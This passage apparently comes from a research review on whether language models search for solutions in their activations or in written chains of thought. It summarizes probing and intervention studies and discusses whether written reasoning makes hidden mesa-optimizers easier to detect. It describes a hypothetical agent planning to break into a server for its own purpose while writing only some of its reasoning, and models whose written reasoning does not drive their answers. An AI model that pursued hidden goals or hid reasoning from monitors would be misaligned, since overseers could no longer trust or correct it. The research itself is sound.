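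The model stores a set of reachable points at the position for each point. If the set for point 1 contains point 3, and the set for point 3 contains point 5, the next layer can add point 5 to the set for point 1. The model does this for all points in parallel, so each set can double in size at every layer. This method explained nearly all the problems that the trained models solved, and the analysis did not detect it in an untrained model. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), a theoretical paper, contains a similar construction in which the stored sets cover 2ᴶ steps after *J* layers.

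The models learned to search only when trained on suitable examples. In ordinary random graphs, the goal is usually one or two steps ahead, and a model trained on them did badly when the goal was further away. Saparov got nearly perfect results by training on graphs where simple rules of thumb fail and varying how far ahead the model had to look. A model trained on distances of up to 12 steps also handled 13 and 14, but nothing longer. Ordinary training text is full of useful shortcuts, so a language model may be much less likely to learn a general method of search from it.

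Some networks find routes without having alternatives to consider. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues in which a small transformer learned to find paths in trees, which are graphs that branch out from a root. It worked backwards from the goal, climbing one level of the tree per network layer. Every point in a tree has only one parent, so a path traced back towards the root never forks. This part of the transformer's method therefore took several steps in its activations but involved no choice.

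### Plans and unwritten steps in language models

The best-known example of planning in a language model concerns rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activations for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line leading to that word.

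In this example, the model represented two candidate words before writing either, and the one it eventually wrote influenced the words before it. The experiment did not identify a separate score for how well each word would work. The first line's sound and subject might activate both words to different degrees, and the model might write the more strongly activated one. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that explanations of this type hold only for the prompts studied, whereas an explanation based on the weights applies to all inputs.

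Other research concerns questions that need an unstated intermediate fact, such as "In which country was the writer of *Emma* born?" According to Pan and colleagues, several studies found that early layers identify the intermediate fact (Jane Austen) and later layers use it to find the answer. In one of these studies, by Biran and colleagues, many errors occurred because the model identified the intermediate fact too late. Feeding the late result back into an earlier layer could correct these errors, which is direct evidence that a fixed stack of layers limits unwritten reasoning.

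But models often answer such questions without the intermediate step. Pan and colleagues report a study in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three after the researchers removed questions that a direct association could answer. Even when a model does take the step, it follows a chain of facts and doesn't need to propose several authors and reject all but one. There is therefore much more evidence of unwritten reasoning than of unwritten search.

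*Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, uses the term mesa-optimization in a different sense. It analyses transformers trained on simple sequences and finds that the forward pass sets up a small learning problem based on the input. The network solves this problem by a method similar to gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts one solution in whichever direction reduces its error. This gives the network an internal objective, the condition that is hardest to establish in most other cases. But the method improves a single solution instead of comparing several, and the objective is to predict a sequence well. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore do not count it as an example of a network pursuing a goal through its actions.

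### Models that feed their activations back

Latent reasoning models can take many steps in sequence without writing them down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* examines one such model, Huginn-0125, a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters. It runs a block of four layers up to 30 times before answering. The number of loops varied during training, so the final layers learned to produce an answer after any loop. The researchers could therefore see which answer the model would give after each one.

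The study used 260 questions, each with four answers, and tried the answers in 25 orders. One question asks what starfish are, given that they are not fish. The model first gave similar probabilities to all four options, then favoured "fish", then switched to "echinoderm". The study counts a switch as backtracking if one answer leads for at least three loops in a row, and a different answer later leads for at least three in a row and becomes the final answer.

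In 72% of these switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question. The study gives the chance rate as 25%, but all the reported switches were away from wrong answers, and each question had only three of those. A fairer baseline is therefore one third, which is still far below 72%. Only 52% of the switches ended at the right answer.

Trials with a switch were 34% more accurate than trials without one, but they may have involved different questions, so this does not show that switching improved the answers. The study also tested whether the model settled sooner when the wrong options were obviously unrelated to the question. The abstract says that this shortened the exploration by 54%, but the main text says that the harder questions took 54% more steps, which implies a reduction of only about 35%.

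These results do not meet all the conditions for search. The model does not have to generate candidates, because the question supplies them. Its changing probabilities could be scores that it uses to choose between the candidates, or the output of a process that never compares them. For example, a model that gradually accumulates evidence might also favour one answer early and another later. The researchers did not alter the activations, so they could not tell which explanation was correct.

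### A comparison of written and latent training

Cheng and Zhang (2026) did make such alterations in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*. They trained five small transformers from scratch on 400,000 problems made of statements such as "A is B" and "B is C". Each problem asked which of two candidates followed from a given starting term. The correct candidate was three to six links away in training and up to 12 links away in later tests. The five models had the same basic design but differed in what they did between reading the question and answering it.

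| Model | Before it answers | Result on 7 to 12 links | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing further | Worse than both latent models | How many statements lead to each candidate |
| Written steps | Writes the shortest proof | Worst of the five | How many links the possible first steps have |
| Blank tokens | Processes six identical tokens | Worse than both latent models | How many statements lead to each candidate |
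| Latent, question available | Feeds activations back over six positions | Second best | Little effect from either |
| Latent, question hidden | Does the same, but must answer from the six results alone | Best | Little effect from either |

Most of the models did well within the range they had trained on. The longer problems showed that some had relied on features of the graphs that happened to correlate with the answer. Cheng and Zhang confirmed this by changing those features without changing the correct answer.

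To study how the latent models reached their answers, they then made pairs of problems that differed only in where two links led, which reversed the correct answer. Partway through one problem, they replaced the model's activations with those from the other and checked whether its answer changed. In the latent model that could not look back at the question, replacing activations at an early step could change the answer if the problems differed near the starting term. If the difference was further along the chain, only replacements at later steps could change it. This is what one would expect if the model was gradually extending the set of terms it could reach.

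Cheng and Zhang traced this process to eight of the model's 20 components. With only those eight working normally, the model's answers on longer problems agreed with the full model's 90.9% of the time. Disabling those eight instead reduced agreement to 52.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance with two options. One attention head finds statements that begin with a term already reached and retrieves the terms they lead to. Another component helps add the retrieved terms to the model's activations for the next step.

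This is good evidence that a model can learn to explore a graph without writing out its steps and without examples of how to do it. It is weaker evidence that latent search is better than written search, because the model that wrote its steps was trained only on shortest proofs, which show no searching. It had to choose the correct first link without trying any others, and nothing in its training had taught it to go back after a wrong choice. Saparov notes more generally that a model that writes only the next correct step may have to search within a forward pass to avoid a wrong turn.

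In the Stream of Search experiment, training on searches with dead ends worked better than training on clean solutions. This suggests that a fair comparison with latent reasoning would train the writing model on texts that also explore several branches. Such training might still not be enough on large graphs, where Saparov's models struggled even when they wrote out their search.

The comparison is also limited to four-layer models and one artificial task. Cheng and Zhang mention two other studies from 2026, in which Aswal and colleagues and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues question claims of search in latent models. Similar patterns can appear in models that do not feed their activations back, and they do not always affect the answer. By replacing activations and disabling components, Cheng and Zhang answer the second concern for their own model, but not for latent reasoning models in general.

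### Whether following every option counts as search

The graph models extend many routes at once without rating them or dropping those that look worse, so on a strict reading they don't meet the generate-and-evaluate definition of search. But breadth-first search, a standard search algorithm, doesn't rate routes either. It explores every route in order of length and only tests whether it has reached the goal.

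That test satisfies the definition if the network applies it to the options and uses the result to choose. The score can be a simple pass or fail, as in the arithmetic puzzle. In Saparov's task, the options for the next step are the points directly linked to the start. The model can check whether each option's set of reachable points includes the goal, then select one that passes. This evaluation can come after the step that extends the sets, so that step does not need to include a score.

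Cheng and Zhang found some evidence for such a test in their latent model. When they replaced the signal the model uses to look up information with one from a run that began at a different term, the model's support for the correct candidate fell. It also fell when they kept the original signal but swapped the two candidates' positions in the graph. When they made both changes together, the support recovered. The model's answer therefore depends on a match between the terms it has reached and the candidates, which is a simple form of evaluation.

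This is clear evidence of search in the activations, but of a limited kind. The question supplies the candidates and the standard for judging them, and the model doesn't have to choose which branches to explore further. A network can't practically explore billions of options, so on harder problems it would need some way to estimate which are promising. The Sokoban network has a simple version of this, since obstacles weaken a route before it is complete. No experiment described here has isolated a score for how promising each option is in a large language model and shown that changing it changes which option the model chooses.

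## Whether the written candidates and checks decide the answer

A model that writes out a search also computes a great deal that it doesn't write, so its written candidates and checks may or may not decide its answer. The model might answer with whichever candidate its written checks approve, and would have answered differently if those checks had come out differently. It might instead settle on an answer before writing the search, so that the search only appears to produce it. Or it might propose and judge the candidates in its activations, and use the text to store the results and keep the steps in order. These possibilities predict different results when researchers alter the text or read the activations.

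| Test | If the text does the choosing | If the answer is fixed before the text | If the activations judge and the text stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short | The answer often changes | The answer stays the same | The answer changes if the network cannot quickly recompute what is missing |
| Insert a false verdict | The model follows it | The answer stays the same | The model often notices and writes a correction |
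| Read the final answer from the activations | Impossible until the text settles on it | Possible from the start | Increasingly possible as results accumulate |
| Read whether a candidate is correct from the activations | Impossible until the verdict is written | Possible, but with no effect on the answer | Possible before the verdict is written |

A model may work differently on different questions. It could recall a capital city before writing anything, but need its text to try out combinations of numbers. It could also change within one chain of thought, searching during the first half and then going over an answer it has already settled on.

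### Cutting the text short and adding mistakes

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports influential early tests on a 175-billion-parameter model that predates reasoning models. The model answered multiple-choice questions after writing a few sentences of reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

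In another experiment, the researchers put a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The correct option was slightly closer to 6%, so the model had evidently not kept the correct answer separately from its written reasoning.

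Lanham and colleagues summarized each experiment with a score that is 0 if the alteration never changes the answer and rises as it changes more answers.

| Questions | Effect of cutting the text | Effect of a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
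| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The LogiQA and HellaSwag results show that written reasoning can influence an answer without improving it. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the model's answers but hardly affected its accuracy. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no improvement on any task, and paraphrasing it made little difference, so the benefit of the reasoning seems to have come from its content.

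However, the experiment with mistakes can miss cases where the model uses its text. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have read the mistake and corrected it. Both are scored as no effect, although the model used its text in the second case.

### Errors that models notice and repair

Reasoning models often correct mistakes, and they do so in writing. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight models on science and logic problems and on 600 mathematics problems that all nine could solve. They interrupted each chain of thought at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and altered it in one of seven ways, such as adding a wrong step, inventing a mathematical fact or inserting a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued from each altered text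 eight times.

In most cases, at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer on nearly every problem. The smallest model recovered least well, and early alterations did more damage than late ones. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number that is 12 less than nine times the original. When the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9, the model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the equation in the problem.

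Another language model labelled 15.3% of sentences in unaltered reasoning as expressing doubt. This share rose after an alteration and returned to normal within about five sentences. Recovering from a wrong step made the reasoning about 9 to 32% longer in eight of the nine models, and almost five times as long in the other.

The results fit best with a network that evaluates the text it reads, including text that it appears to have written itself. The models followed wrong written steps less often than would be expected if the written steps alone determined the answer. They also stopped to correct those steps, which they would have had no reason to do if the text had no role.

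In a further experiment, one model wrote the first 30% of the reasoning, the researchers altered it, and another model finished. QwQ-32B, a strong model, recovered in 97.1% of cases when it continued text by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model recovered in only 67.1% of cases when it continued QwQ's text, barely more than the 65.3% it achieved with its own. Recovery depended much more on which model continued the text than on which model had written it.

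These problems were within every model's ability, though, and most of the alterations affected only one step, so the network could often recompute the right result from the question and the rest of the text. Losing or corrupting a single result might matter much more on a harder problem.

Paraphrasing preserved the meaning but was the most consistently harmful alteration. It removed many expressions of doubt, reducing their share to 6.8%, and the models then continued in the same confident style. When the paraphrase came early, four of five models wrote about 60% less. Adding "Wait" after an alteration helped, especially when the inserted text was the start of reasoning about an unrelated subject. Phrases like this seem to affect whether the model keeps checking, even when they add no information about the problem. Lanham and colleagues found no such sensitivity to wording in their older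 model, perhaps because its reasoning was only a few sentences long and contained few expressions of doubt to remove.

### Which sentences change the outcome

Inserting errors creates text that the model would probably not have written. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this by letting the model write its own alternatives. They stopped at each sentence of a chain of thought and generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started again without it. From the second group, they used only those whose replacement sentence had a different meaning. They then measured the importance of a sentence *S* as

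importance(*S*) = D(answers without *S* ‖ answers with *S*),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A sentence has an importance of zero if the model gives each answer equally often with and without it.

The study used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten difficult mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that backtracked, influenced the answer more than calculations did. When the researchers instead made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations seemed most important. The two methods give different results because a calculation may be necessary for the answer and still follow predictably from an earlier decision to perform it.

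The model solved each of these problems in 25 to 75% of its attempts. Two attempts at the same prompt can reach different answers only because the software sampled different tokens along the way, so the prompt and the weights alone did not determine the answer, and the written text helped determine it. This argument does not apply to questions that a model answers the same way every time.

In one of the problems, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first wrote that the answer was 20. In its thirteenth sentence, it wrote that it would convert the number to decimal, and its chance of eventually getting the right answer rose sharply. It calculated that the number was 419,430 in decimal and had 19 binary digits. It then identified the conflict with its earlier answer, checked its calculations,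 and found that the first 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110.

To find out whether the earlier candidate affected the later comparison, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence at a time. Blocking the sentence in which the model decided to recheck the answer of 20 strongly affected the sentence that noted the conflict, about 30 sentences later, and also affected the eventual explanation of the error. This is good evidence that the model used its written candidate when it compared the two answers. However, blocking attention can disrupt a model in other ways, and the results agreed only moderately with those from rewriting sentences. The correlation averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

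A low importance score can also be misleading. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a model may write a deleted idea again a few sentences later, so removing it once changes little. The study therefore counts how many times researchers have to remove an idea to keep it out, and measures what happens when it never returns. In the 24 puzzle, deleting the failed attempt 9 + 7 + 5 + 2 = 23 might have no effect because the model tries the same sum again. To find out what the attempt contributed, researchers would have to keep it out of the rest of the text.

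### Answers that researchers can read early

On easy questions, a model's answer is often available before the text appears to reach it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, which have 671 billion and 120 billion parameters. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer partway through the reasoning:

- A probe combined activations from all positions so far.
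- The researchers stopped the model and made it answer immediately.
- Another language model read the text and reported any answer that it had indicated.

The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, where many questions mainly require recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science problems. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the immediate answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the reader of the text could tell what the model would answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began close to chance and improved gradually.

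Boppana and colleagues measured the difference by comparing how quickly the probe and the reader improved as the text went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its activations on hard questions too. Model size also mattered. On MMLU-Redux, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 started near chance and became accurate mainly in the second half of the reasoning.

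On an MMLU question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began, and its confidence never changed. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Those passages contained candidates and assessments, so a reader could easily mistake them for the search that produced the answer. On a question about the programming language Python, by contrast, R1 initially favoured the answer for Python 2, then identified the question as being about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

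The MMLU results are evidence that the written text did not determine the answers, but they do not show that a hidden search did, because the model may have recalled the answers.

Boppana and colleagues also looked at backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. In the 215 of R1's 522 MMLU responses where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, these events occurred in 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in the other responses. That is just under half the rate, which is much weaker evidence than the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large changes of belief. On MMLU, R1's reconsiderations tended to follow changes in the probe's prediction, while GPT-OSS's tended to come before them. The results also depended on how many steps the researchers allowed between a reconsideration and a change in the prediction.

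*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that even on harder tests, about 32 to 67% of the reasoning came after the model's predicted answer last changed. Much of this text may be unnecessary, but some of it could be checking. For example, a model that finds the right expression in the 24 puzzle has to verify it afterwards, and a successful check leaves the answer unchanged. We would need to know what the model would have done if the check had failed to show that the later text played no part.

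Changing the activations gives stronger evidence of an early decision. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool, such as a search engine. A probe could predict the decision with high confidence before the model began to respond, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations towards the opposite decision changed what the model did in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and the model often justified the new decision in its reasoning.

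In the cases that flipped, changing the activations determined the decision, and the text supplied reasons for it. But in the settings where only 7% flipped, the early signal may not have controlled the decision, or the change may have been too weak. Whether to use a tool is a choice between two options, so these results are weak evidence of how a model would choose among thousands of expressions.

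### A candidate about to be written

A probe that reads an answer from a model's activations may be detecting a word the model is about to write rather than an answer it has chosen. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated these two possibilities using artificial reasoning problems, each with several possible answers. They looked at correct solutions in which the model mentioned a wrong candidate before it named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer, both from the activations just before the wrong candidate.

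In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was 96.6% accurate, against a chance rate of 23.4%. The second was 22.1% accurate, against 18.6% for chance. The final answer also became much easier to decode as the model approached writing it. Accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before. A researcher who tested only the last of these positions might conclude that the model had decided much earlier.

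Llama-3.1-8B, the other model in this experiment, did no better than chance on these problems without written reasoning but solved 51.1% with it. Together with the probe results, this suggests that at least some answers emerge while the model writes.

For MMLU questions, Han and colleagues used Qwen3-8B and a probe that could draw on all the reasoning so far. Here, unlike in the earlier results, the probe read the final answer much more easily than the next candidate. Because the model, task and type of probe had all changed, the researchers could not tell which caused the difference. The type of probe could matter a great deal, since Boppana and colleagues found that probes limited to one position performed near chance even on questions where probes that combined many positions succeeded. The low score for the final answer on the artificial problems could therefore mean that the model had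 not decided, or that its decision was spread across positions that the probe did not read.

### Hidden signals of correctness

A search also needs an evaluator, and there is some evidence of one in the activations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, divided chains of thought at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" and identified the answer the model reached in each part. They then trained a probe to predict whether that answer was correct.

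They measured how often the probe would score a correct answer above an incorrect one, where chance is 50%. The result was about 67% for an 8-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and over 90% for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. Probes trained on one set of mathematics problems often worked on another, but did much worse on logic. The signal may be specific to certain kinds of problem, or the probe may have learned only part of a more general signal.

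Before the model had written a complete candidate answer to check, its activations already contained some information about whether the attempt would succeed. When an 8-billion-parameter model solved mathematics problems, the probe's best accuracy was 79%. Accuracy was only 14% lower a tenth of the way through the part that led to the answer, and 5% lower near the end of that part.

Some of this early information might be about the problem itself. Models are wrong more often on hard problems, so a probe could predict errors by detecting difficulty, without judging the candidate. Comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem would rule this out. Zhang and colleagues also did not change the signal to see whether the model would accept a different answer. They found a signal that could work as an evaluator, but did not show that the model uses it to select answers.

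The models seemed to make poor use of whatever the signal contained. They often kept writing after their activations indicated that the answer was right, and letting the probe decide when to stop reduced the amount of reasoning by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model little reason to stop early, so a model could be good at evaluating its answers and still write many unnecessary checks.

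### What makes a model write "wait"

If the activations encode an assessment of a candidate, something must turn an unfavourable assessment into a written change of direction. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) identified one contributor to this process in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained to predict text, and a reasoning model made from it by further training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

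The researchers ran the same chains of thought through both models and recorded the activations shortly before a backtrack. They subtracted the average activations across the reasoning to get a pattern called a direction. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it write words such as "wait" and "hmm" more often. The direction worked best when it came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, usually at the start of the preceding sentence. The activations therefore contained something relevant to the backtrack before it appeared in the text.

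A direction computed only from the original model's activations worked about as well. It closely resembled the direction from the reasoning model, with a similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical. But neither direction made the original model backtrack. The further training seems to have connected an existing representation to a new behaviour.

Ward and colleagues also found that the direction did not directly make the word "wait" more likely. They don't know what it represents. It was active in many places where the model didn't backtrack, and sometimes inactive where the model did. Adding random noise also made the model write "wait" more often. The direction might track uncertainty, a failed comparison or something less specific, and it is probably one of several triggers for backtracking.

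### How a written check can be idle

A written check can fail to contribute to the answer in two ways. The model may write the verdict as a learned pattern, without comparing anything, as Patel's model did when it wrote that nothing matched. Or it may make the comparison and write an accurate verdict that nothing later depends on, as may have happened when R1 went through the options for "New World Order".

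These faults require different tests. To find out whether a verdict depends on the candidate, researchers can replace a failing candidate with one that passes and let the model write its verdict again. To find out whether the choice depends on the verdict, they can keep the candidate and reverse the verdict. The effect of reversing a verdict on a candidate *c* is then

effect = P(the model answers *c* | the text says that *c* passes) − P(the model answers *c* | the text says that *c* fails).

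The result is close to 1 if the model follows the written verdict and close to 0 if the verdict makes no difference. Models choose tokens partly at random, so each probability has to be estimated from many continuations.

Arithmetic is a poor subject for this test. If someone changes the trace so that 20 counts as a success, the model can easily detect that 20 is not 24 and correct the verdict, so the effect would be small even if written verdicts normally mattered. A better test would use a verdict that takes a long time to work out, such as whether a program handles a complicated case correctly. Researchers would remove the working, leave only the verdict, and reverse it in half of the continuations. A model that cannot quickly repeat the work would have to rely on the written verdict.

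If the model goes on to write that the verdict is wrong, it has used its own evaluator. If it reaches the right answer without comment, it may have ignored the verdict or corrected it silently, as Pan and colleagues report models sometimes do. The researchers would also need a version that states the original verdict in different words, because von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing alone can change what a model does next. Their experiments and those of Lanham and colleagues come close to this test, but they mostly introduced mistakes into facts and calculation steps, not into the model's verdicts on rival candidates.

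### How training moves work between text and activations

Training can change how a model divides its search between written reasoning and the forward pass. A model can begin to use abilities in its text that it already had but did not express. In one case, reasoning training led a model to backtrack using a direction that already existed in its activations. Training on written reasoning may also strengthen the model's internal evaluation of correctness. Zhang and colleagues found a much clearer signal of correctness in a reasoning model than in a similar model without that training, although the two models had also produced different kinds of solutions.

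Training can also move work from written steps into the forward pass. In 2024, Deng and colleagues trained a model with its intermediate steps written out, then removed those steps a few at a time while continuing to train it on the correct answers. The model had to make up for the missing text with computation in its activations. Some later methods instead train latent reasoning models to replace written steps with activations.

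The model may already have the beginnings of a way to answer without the written steps. Pan and colleagues describe a study by Dutta and colleagues in which a model followed written steps while also working toward the answer directly from the question. Training that removed the text could strengthen this direct route without preserving the steps. Pan and colleagues consider it an open question whether models that learn from written reasoning in this way keep a step-by-step process or replace it with statistical shortcuts.

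Models that reason without writing may well rely on shortcuts. In one study that Pan and colleagues describe, models doing unwritten arithmetic treated operations as if their order did not matter. They did well on questions with a fixed format but failed when the researchers shuffled the information. Another study found that the training data a model needs to learn the full process without writing it out grows exponentially with the number of steps, although starting with easier problems reduces the amount considerably.

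A model that now solves the 24 puzzle by writing out failed attempts could learn from such training to search in its activations, to use a better rule of thumb or to memorize answers. Training that rewards only the answer doesn't directly reward search over the other methods, and the model will probably end up with whichever is easiest to learn.

Longer searches would be harder to fit into a fixed number of layers. If training still allowed some text, the model would probably drop the steps that its network can most easily redo, such as simple comparisons, and keep results that it needs much later. Qwen's behaviour in the Countdown experiments fits this, since it stopped writing verdicts but still wrote candidates. If training allowed no text, accuracy should fall on problems that need many dependent attempts, unless the model finds a shortcut or can feed its activations back into the network.

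Researchers could find out which of these had happened by testing the model before and after training. Testing it on new puzzles where the usual rules of thumb fail would show whether it had kept a general method. To confirm that the written search had become a hidden one, they would also have to find competing candidates in the model's activations and show that the candidates' scores affect its choice.

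## The case that written search makes hidden mesa-optimizers a smaller worry

A model that can search in text may have less need to search in its activations. If it makes long plans, it has to write parts of them down, and a reader may then be able to see what standard it uses to choose between options. People who find written reasoning reassuring rely on these claims, and each has some support. How far the claims hold depends on how developers build and train models, and some developers are already trying designs that would make the claims weaker.

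### When training favours search

Hubinger and colleagues did not expect every trained network to become a mesa-optimizer. Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so training need not produce a network that searches for moves. Harder tasks require selecting good behaviour from a vast number of possibilities. Training can do this in advance by finding weights that encode good heuristics, or the trained network can do it by searching while it runs.

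Hubinger and colleagues describe the choice with a simple model. A task comes in *N* different situations, each of which needs its own behaviour. Training has *P* bits of selection to spend. It costs *f*(*x*) of these to produce a network that can do *x* bits of selection for itself, and training spreads the rest over the *N* situations. Each situation then benefits from a total of

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

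bits. The total is greatest when one more bit of selection by the network would cost *N* bits of training. Suppose that *f*(*x*) = *x*², a cost invented for illustration. If *P* is large enough, the best *x* is *N*/2, so the network would do 5 bits of selection itself with 10 situations and 50 bits with 100. A heuristic for one situation may be useless in the next, but a search can work in all of them, so varied tasks favour search.

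Several other conditions matter in the 2019 analysis, and most of them bear on reasoning models.

| Condition | Effect according to Hubinger and colleagues | In a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Varied tasks | Favour search | Training covers mathematics, code and much else |
| A bias towards simple networks | Favours search, because a search routine can be simpler than a list of right answers | Applies to written and hidden search alike |
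| Tasks that reward predicting people | Favour search, because people often search | Most of the training text comes from people |
| Memory between steps | Favours search | The text and the stored activations both provide it |
| A limit on running time | Favours heuristics | Restricts each forward pass much more than the text |
| Search that programmers supply | Reduces the need to learn one | The sampling loop contains no search |

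The main reason to expect search to happen in the text is that a search within a forward pass has to finish by the last layer. When a network must finish quickly, heuristics learned in training work better than search at run time. Written search has much more time, since it can continue for thousands of tokens. By this reasoning, a reasoning model should search more overall than a model that answers at once, but most of the extra search should be in its text.

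Training improves a network in small steps, so it may also miss a search algorithm that helps only once most of its parts are in place. Human text gives a language model a head start on written search because it contains many examples of people trying things and checking them, but it has no examples of hidden search to copy. This fits the finding that Llama learned to use written checks after brief training on examples, while Saparov's transformers learned to search graphs in their activations only with carefully chosen problems. However, Cheng and Zhang's latent models learned to explore graphs without examples, so training can sometimes find a hidden method by itself.

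### Whether written search replaces hidden search

Hubinger and colleagues come closest to the reassuring argument when they remark that a tree search written by programmers reduces the benefit of learning one. But a reasoning model learned its written search rather than being given it by programmers, so if that search counts as internal, the model may already be a mesa-optimizer. The remark applies to reasoning models only as the general idea that one search can substitute for another.

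Even this idea needs an assumption that the 2019 model lacks. Suppose a network can do *h* bits of selection in its activations and *t* bits in its text, at training costs of *g*(*h*) and *w*(*t*). The total for each situation becomes

(*P* − *g*(*h*) − *w*(*t*)) / *N* + *h* + *t*.

If *P* is large enough to cover both hidden and written search, the best *h* is still where one more bit of hidden selection takes *N* bits of training, however few bits the written search needs. With *g*(*h*) = *h*² and ten situations, the network would do 5 bits of hidden selection with or without text. Written search would add to the hidden search, because in this model more selection always improves the result.

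Written search replaces hidden search if the task needs only a limited amount of selection. Suppose a puzzle needs 10 bits of selection, about as many as the 24 puzzle with 2, 5, 7 and 9, and more selection brings no benefit. If *h* bits of hidden selection carry a penalty of *h*², *t* bits of written selection carry a penalty of *t*, and heuristics contribute nothing, the total penalty is smallest with half a bit of selection in the activations and 9.5 bits in the text.

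Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards resembles this second case on problems a model can already solve, since a correct answer earns the same reward however much search preceded it. On problems the model still fails, more search of either kind could raise the reward. The pressure towards hidden search should therefore be strongest on easy problems and weakest on the hardest ones, where a capable hidden search would be most worrying.

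None of the experiments described so far measures this effect. A direct test would train two copies of a network on the same problems, let only one write out its reasoning, and then look for rival candidates and scores in the activations of both. The closest evidence is that Qwen switched to reaching verdicts on Countdown without writing them down. This partly counts against the argument, because Qwen could have kept writing them.

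### Why long plans have to pass through text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes a different argument that does not depend on what training favours: "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks". Brown-Cohen and colleagues restate and extend it. In their version, when a computation is too long for one forward pass, an ordinary transformer has to pass it through the tokens it writes. If those tokens keep roughly their ordinary meanings, a reader should be able to see some of the reasoning behind any sufficiently long plan.

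Suppose an agent were trying to get into a server for a purpose of its own. It would have to find a weakness, work out what that weakness gave access to, look for a password there and decide how to use it. If the plan had 200 steps, each depending on the last, a network that could fit 15 of them into one forward pass would still have to write down intermediate results many times. An ordinary transformer could not make such a plan if its entire search took place in its activations, which is the kind of search researchers imagined in 2019.

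The argument also applies to agents that work for days. An agent may write notes to itself, summarize its earlier work or send messages to other agents. Sheffield and colleagues point out that none of this lengthens the longest unwritten chain, as long as it is all in ordinary text.

But even if the argument holds, a reader is guaranteed to see only some of the reasoning. A model has to write down only what later passes need and cannot easily work out again, so it might record a server's address without recording why it is trying to get in. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a readable point in a computation shows only part of its state at that moment, which falls far short of explaining the algorithm.

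Applying a preference also takes much less depth than making a plan. Working out the consequences of an action may take hundreds of steps, but a network can store a preference in its weights and apply it in a single comparison. For example, the chess network's leaning towards safe moves worked within one forward pass. A model that always takes whichever option seems most likely to earn a high score can do so without a long chain of reasoning, and it may never write that it chooses this way.

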